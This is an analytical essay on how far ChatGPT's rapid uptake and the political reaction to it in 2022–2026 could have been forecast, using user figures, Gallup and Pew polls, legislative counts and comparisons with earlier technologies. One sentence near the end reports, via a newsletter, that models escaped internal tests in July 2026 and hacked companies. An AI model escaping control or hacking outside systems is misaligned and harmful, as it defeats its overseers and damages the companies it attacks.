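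These examples gave companies good reason to be nervous, but they are weaker evidence about demand. Their owners shut down Tay and Galactica out of embarrassment, not for lack of users, and Tay attracted a great deal of attention in its one day. BlenderBot 3 is a better example of a chatbot the public didn't much want, since Meta left it running and it never caught on.

There were also successes, though the best known were in China or had a narrower purpose. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014, and its developers later reported that it had talked to more than 660 million people. Replika, an app for creating an artificial friend, had millions of sign-ups by 2022. So OpenAI's team was wrong to think there were no successful precedents, at least if companionship counts. Anyone who knew about Xiaoice had evidence that huge numbers of people would talk to a machine,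 though not that they would use one for practical tasks such as writing a cover letter.

GitHub Copilot provided evidence that people would use a language model at work. More than a million developers tried it during its year as a preview. GitHub began charging $10 a month in June 2022, and within weeks Copilot had about 400,000 subscribers. Programmers evidently found it worth paying for even though it was often wrong. But they are unusually willing to try new software, and they can check a suggestion by running the code.

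The most useful comparison was probably with DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, image generators that reached the public in 2022. People posted the pictures online in large numbers. At the end of September, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 and announced that more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over 2 million images a day. DALL-E 2 was free to try and appealed to people with no technical skills, and OpenAI published these figures two months before it released ChatGPT.

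A forecaster who started from DALL-E 2 would have considered a million users quite likely for a free chatbot, but tens of millions improbable. The employee whose colleagues laughed at the idea of a million users therefore had the better argument. The forecaster might have given a 60% chance of fewer than 2 million users after two months, a 30% chance of 2 to 20 million, and a 10% chance of more than 20 million. These percentages are invented, but they seem defensible given what was known that autumn. By these estimates, the actual result would have had a 10% chance, or 3.3 bits of surprise, about as much as getting heads three times in a row.

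Outsiders also had to guess whether there would be a free chatbot at all. According to The Verge, the team had considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, and some members wanted to wait for GPT-4. Schulman made the final decision to launch only about two weeks beforehand. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 30% chance that any company would release a capable, free, general-purpose chatbot that winter, and a 10% chance that it would then attract more than 20 million people. The combined probability would be 3%, or 5.1 bits of surprise. Some OpenAI staff reportedly feared that competitors would release a chatbot first, which suggests that one was likely to appear before long even if OpenAI had held back. The analyst could have been fairly confident that a release would come within two or three years, but could not have predicted the month.

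### From trying ChatGPT to using it every day

Growth after the first winter was uneven. About a year after the launch, Digital Trends wrote that the number of users had been shrinking for months. OpenAI said in November 2023 that about 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. Weekly use is a stricter measure than UBS's monthly one, so if UBS was right, ChatGPT had grown since January, but much more slowly than in its first two months. A sceptic could reasonably have thought that most people who would ever want a chatbot had already tried one.

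ChatGPT's growth then picked up again. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, reports the company's figure of more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts the total at under 400 million in January 2025 and nearly 800 million in August. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025, with faster growth in poorer countries than in rich ones. The economist David Deming, a co-author of that paper, later gave a figure of roughly 900 million weekly users in a podcast episode, *I read the AI usage reports*. These figures all come from OpenAI or from researchers working with its data, and they may count people with separate home and work accounts twice.

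Chatterji and colleagues had a program sort a sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic, and found that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming was a fairly small part. This may help explain why experts misjudged demand, since the most successful product built on a language model in 2022 was for programmers, but most people wanted something closer to a search engine that could also give advice and draft letters.

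Adoption at work has been slower and steadier. Gallup asks a random sample of American employees how often they use AI of any kind in their jobs. The 2026 figures in this table come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, and the earlier ones from its *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*.

| How often employees use AI at work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
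| A few times a year or more | 21% | – | 40% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 11% | – | 19% | 32% |
| Daily | – | 4% | 8% | 16% |

More than half of American employees have used AI in their jobs, but fewer than a third of those people use it every day. Daily use is 44% in technology companies, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in most other industries. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most have noticed no difference in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they need.

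Employers' decisions explain only part of the pattern. In a 2025 survey by Epoch AI, 36% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot, so many were evidently using one their employer hadn't provided. People also seem to find more uses with practice. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. That analysis leaves out anyone who sent nothing in the first four weeks after signing up, so it is weak evidence about people who lost interest at once.

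These slower trends are closer to what foresight units usually study. Suppose an official had predicted in 2021 that the typical American worker would take most of a decade to start using AI daily. That forecast could still prove right, since 84% of employees were not using AI every day in August 2026. But it would not have helped in December 2022, when millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time and many schools were already banning it.

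## Whether the political reaction could have been foreseen

On 20 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the Conservative MP Luke Evans read the House of Commons a speech written by an AI program. Parallel Parliament's *Christmas Adjournment* (2022) records some of the text, which praised Britain's management of its economy even though the country had had three prime ministers and a government bond crisis that year. Evans later said he had used the speech to raise concerns about regulation because AI was advancing so rapidly.

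Other politicians reacted that winter. In January New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices, and Congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that called on Congress to examine AI. In February the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act proposed adding programs that write complex text to the law's high-risk list. On 8 March committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on AI.

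All of this happened before OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. The original ChatGPT was therefore enough to interest some politicians, though the reaction was smaller than the one that followed.

### How much attention rose

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) searches the proceedings of around 80 national legislatures for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its *AI Index Report 2023* shows mentions falling from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which covers a slightly different set of countries, shows them rising from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023.

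| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in about 80 legislatures | 1,247 | 2,175 | 1.7 times as many |
| Mentions in the UK Parliament | 146 | 405 | 2.8 times as many |
| Mentions in the US Congress | 138 | 240 | 1.7 times as many |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 | 2.1 times as many |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | 7.3 times as many |

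The witness figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The British and American mentions for 2022 and 2023 come from different editions of the report, but the editions' running totals for earlier years nearly agree for both countries, so the comparison is probably sound.

Mentions of AI in legislatures would probably have grown in 2023 even without ChatGPT. They rose almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, which implies a count of roughly 220 in 2016 and growth of about a third a year until 2022. Another year at that rate would have brought the total to about 1,660, so the earlier trend accounts for a little under half of the increase in 2023. A forecaster who had noticed the dip in 2022 would have expected less growth. The trend was never very regular. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that mentions rose in the American and British legislatures in 2020 but fell in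 Canada's.

These counts also depend on how often a parliament meets. Spain had the most mentions in 2022, with 273, but its running total rose by only 54 between the two editions. Spain held an early election in July 2023, and its parliament did little ordinary business for much of that year, which probably explains the small rise better than a loss of interest in AI.

Attention continued to grow in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports a 21% increase, though it now counts each legislative session only once, so its totals can't extend the earlier series. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, found that attention to AI rose between 2023 and 2026, but speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total even in 2026. That small share suggests that "leading political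 issue" may overstate AI's place in parliaments in 2023, although work is only one of the AI topics that politicians discuss. The data also begin in 2023, so they can't show what ChatGPT changed. In the US, the attention led to little legislation, as Congress passed only one of the 181 AI bills proposed in 2023.

### From GPT-4 to Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4 fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. According to the company, it scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. The main political events of the year followed:

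- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
- 31 March: Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April.
- 16 May: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most powerful models.
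- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of three leading laboratories, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 14 June: the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, with specific duties for the makers of foundation models.
- 1–2 November: ministers and officials from more than two dozen countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

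The European Parliament went much further than the Council had in December 2022. Its text would have required makers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks before selling the models, and to register them in an EU database. It would also have required makers of models that generate text or pictures to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

Britain's policy changed the most abruptly. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the government acknowledged the "transformative potential of foundation models" in a white paper of March 2023 but called it "premature" to regulate them specifically. It also set up a £100 million taskforce, mainly to build British capacity in such models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to discuss the risk to humanity's survival. In June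 he announced the summit and shifted the taskforce's focus to safety. Its new leader was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the letter calling for a pause.

The government knew about ChatGPT when it published the white paper, and by then anyone who read a newspaper knew how popular it was. It still planned for a fairly ordinary regulatory question that existing agencies could handle over time. Within about ten weeks, the prime minister was inviting other governments to a summit. This is good evidence that the government was surprised by how politically prominent AI became. It isn't conclusive, because ministers who wanted economic growth might have expected a public outcry and hoped to wait for it to pass.

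Earlier British documents had a similar outlook. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were more mundane. The committee misjudged the later political mood, but it did suggest a global summit in London by the end of 2019, four years before Britain hosted one. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". These papers fit the pattern of officials who expected AI to spread but thought politicians could deal with it at their own pace.

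### GPT-4, the warnings or the users

The political reaction of 2023 has at least three possible causes: the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the experts' warnings, and the large number of people using ChatGPT. Because all three coincided that spring, annual totals of bills, mentions and witnesses would look the same whichever was responsible.

Opinion polls are somewhat better because they have dates. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The earlier figures in this table come from Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023), and the latest from the research firm SSRS.

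| | 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 9% |

Pew surveyed Americans in December 2022, after ChatGPT had launched and gained more than a million users, and found that concern about AI had hardly changed since 2021. Concern then rose 14 points over the next eight months, which a Pew researcher quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* called "a notable shift in public opinion". The launch alone evidently did not alarm Americans at once. But those eight months included GPT-4, both open letters and most of ChatGPT's early growth, so we can't tell from the poll which of these raised concern.

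Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that concern did not grow simply because more Americans were paying attention to AI. The share who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% to 33%, but in December people in that group were less worried than those who had heard a little, by 31% to 39%. If views within each group had stayed the same, moving people from the second group to the first would have slightly reduced concern. Instead, concern rose by 16 points in one group and 19 in the other, so people at both levels of awareness had either changed their minds or heard something worse about AI.

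The documents sometimes point to the cause of a particular event. Italy's regulator complained that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale, that it did not check users' ages, and that a fault on 20 March had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. These complaints apply equally to the old model and the new one. They concern a service with many users, including children, so Italy's block was a reaction to ChatGPT's use rather than its capabilities.

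In Britain, the warnings seem to have mattered more than capabilities or adoption. No laboratory released a model that was clearly better than GPT-4 between the white paper and the announcement of the summit, and ChatGPT was already famous in March. The open letters, the resignation of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton from Google and Sunak's meeting with the laboratory heads all fell in this period or just before it. But the white paper came out two weeks after GPT-4, and officials must have drafted most of it earlier, so they may have needed a few more weeks to understand what GPT-4 could do.

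GPT-4 was probably more important to the experts than to the public. In the spring of 2023 most people used the free version of ChatGPT, which still ran on GPT-3.5, and only subscribers paying $20 a month could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT. But the pause letter named GPT-4 as its threshold. Ministers could therefore hear about an advance in capability from people who understood it, even if few voters had tried it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in opinion pieces published in leading Swedish newspapers before and after ChatGPT. Its preliminary conclusion was that academics were steering the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

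The warnings would probably not have had the same effect without ChatGPT's users. Bommasani and colleagues had published a warning in 2021 with more than 100 contributors, and OpenAI had called GPT-2 too risky to release in full, but neither led to a summit. GPT-3 was a large advance in capability but had few direct users, and legislatures mentioned AI less in 2022, when InstructGPT and DALL-E 2 came out. By the spring of 2023, a minister who heard that AI might be dangerous could try ChatGPT or ask a teenager at home about it.

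### What politicians said at the time

In their speeches from those months, politicians mostly talked about what should happen next and seldom said what they had expected. The few useful statements are about capability or political attention. Evans spoke about capability, as he was worried by how fast AI was improving. Surprise at the number of users is much harder to find, perhaps because 100 million people using a website is not in itself a problem for a legislator.

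In a Commons debate on 29 June 2023, the Conservative MP Matt Warman asked whether it was not "extraordinary" that the House had never held a general debate on "the issue of our age", according to Parallel Parliament's record. Warman had been a digital minister, so he was partly describing his own colleagues' priorities. He was surprised that Parliament had taken so long to debate AI, not that AI had become important so soon. Someone who had expected AI to stay in the background would have had no reason to find the lack of a debate extraordinary. Warman had also asked for the debate he was opening, so he had reason to stress the subject's importance.

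The debate was one of several in quick succession. Streetguide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023) records a shorter one on 22 May, in which the Labour MP Darren Jones discussed the regulation of AI. The House of Lords Library (2023) also briefed peers for a 24 July debate on the risks of advanced systems.

Lord Clement-Jones's change of tone is better evidence of changing expectations than any recollection, because his earlier view was written down at the time. In 2018, the Lords committee he chaired found existing regulation sufficient. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records him saying in 2023 that the government's approach would amount to "toothless exhortation" and would leave AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed. He was not predicting extinction, and he may have changed his mind gradually.

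### DeepSeek and the Coxon resignation

Two later surges of attention help show what politicians respond to. The first followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several maths and programming tests, and anyone could download it for free. Specialists had earlier warning, because DeepSeek had published V3, the model underneath R1, the previous December and reported that its final training run cost less than $6 million.

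Most politicians took no notice for a week. Then DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's list of free apps in the United States, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for a company. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call the same day. Italy's regulator soon blocked the app, and several governments banned it from official devices.

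DeepSeek's R1 was no more capable on 27 January 2025 than it had been on the 20th. In between, the public began using it and the stock market fell, too close together for their effects to be separated. The reaction also differed from that of 2023. A capable chatbot was no longer news, and politicians were mainly worried that China was catching up cheaply. A burst of attention lasting a few weeks can easily disappear in a yearly total, and this one barely registers in annual figures. Congress heard from 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, fewer than in 2023, and Stanford HAI's long list of the year's major AI policy news has no entry for DeepSeek.

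The second surge began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted that AI developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade was over. Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Lieu, who had used ChatGPT to write his first AI resolution, was promoting a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same bill.

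Little about Coxon's argument was new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with earlier warnings from people at least as senior. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development, which also had much less effect than Coxon's post.

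Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that the public was readier to listen because of data centres, which many people blamed for rising electricity bills. Polls showed that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. A cascade can start from something as arbitrary as who shares a post in its first hour. If that is what happened, nobody could have predicted that Coxon's post would succeed where Sharma's had not.

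New models complicate the picture here as they did in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the release and the resignation in a single issue. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly review of AI news, says that people had already begun to admit their fears before Coxon "turned that cascade into an avalanche". There had been other signs of growing concern:

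- In May the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made AI security much more visible in Washington, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.
- In July, as Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports, models escaped from internal tests and hacked companies, and people across the United States protested against data centres.

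The May case is the best evidence that a new capability can draw politicians' attention without a public scandal. But that capability was hacking, which governments already treated as a national security issue.

Public concern, at least as Pew measures it, can't explain the timing, because it was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026, ten weeks before Coxon's post. But Pew asks whether people lean towards concern or excitement, not how much the subject matters to them, so someone could be mildly concerned about AI for three years before starting to write to their senator about it.

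Attention also did not reliably lead to action. Solender found that congressional leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong but supported a select committee because its members could learn about AI on everyone else's behalf.

### Whether earlier scares gave a base rate

A forecaster in late 2022 could have asked how politicians had reacted to earlier technologies. A few well-known cases give very different answers:

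| Technology | First public milestone | Prominent political response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the cloned sheep | Announcement, February 1997 | President Clinton bars federal money for human cloning, March 1997 | About ten days |
| Napster, a music-sharing service | Launch, June 1999 | US Senate hearing, July 2000 | 13 months |
| Facebook | Opening to the general public, September 2006 | Mark Zuckerberg testifies to Congress, April 2018 | More than 11 years |
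| Libra, a currency planned by Facebook | Announcement, June 2019 | US Senate hearing, July 2019 | Four weeks |
| ChatGPT | Launch, November 2022 | US congressional hearings, March 2023 | 14 weeks |

Mass use was clearly not necessary for a quick response, since cloning and Libra drew one before anyone had cloned a person or spent any Libra. Mass use also did not guarantee a quick response. Facebook had more than two billion users before Zuckerberg had to testify. He testified less than four weeks after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, so the scandal predicts the date of his testimony far better than the number of users does.

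This list can't show how often new technologies provoke a political reaction, because every technology on it did. Satellite navigation and machine translation also reached enormous numbers of people, and politicians mostly left them alone. A proper base rate would need a list of new technologies chosen without regard to how politicians reacted, and someone would have to decide whether ChatGPT belonged with Napster, Dolly or Google Translate. Marketing researchers would have had the same difficulty choosing a similar product.

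The cases can still support rough estimates if the forecaster specifies the exact reaction. Hearings are easy to arrange, and Congress holds many of them. Given a chatbot with tens of millions of users after two months, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a congressional hearing on AI within six months at 80%, in which case the actual hearings would have carried only 0.3 bits of surprise. An international summit within a year, largely about catastrophic risks, would have carried 4.3 bits if the forecaster had given it a 5% chance. Both percentages are guesses, but few people would have considered the two events about equally likely.

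It was also hard to predict what politicians would argue about. Research on automation had led political scientists to expect arguments about compensating workers who lost out, but few politicians were asking for compensation, at least by 2026. When Chueri and Törnberg sorted the proposals in speeches about AI and work, compensation made up 2.3% of them. Support for adoption and investment accounted for 55.2%, regulation and restriction for 21.8%, and training for 20.6%. Radical-right parties, which do well among workers exposed to automation, mostly supported adoption and investment.

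Forecasters might have done better to estimate whether any warning would get politicians' attention than to predict which one would. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's warning as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023. If each of five had an independent one-in-five chance of getting that attention, the chance that at least one would was 67%, and officials could have prepared for that without knowing which it would be.
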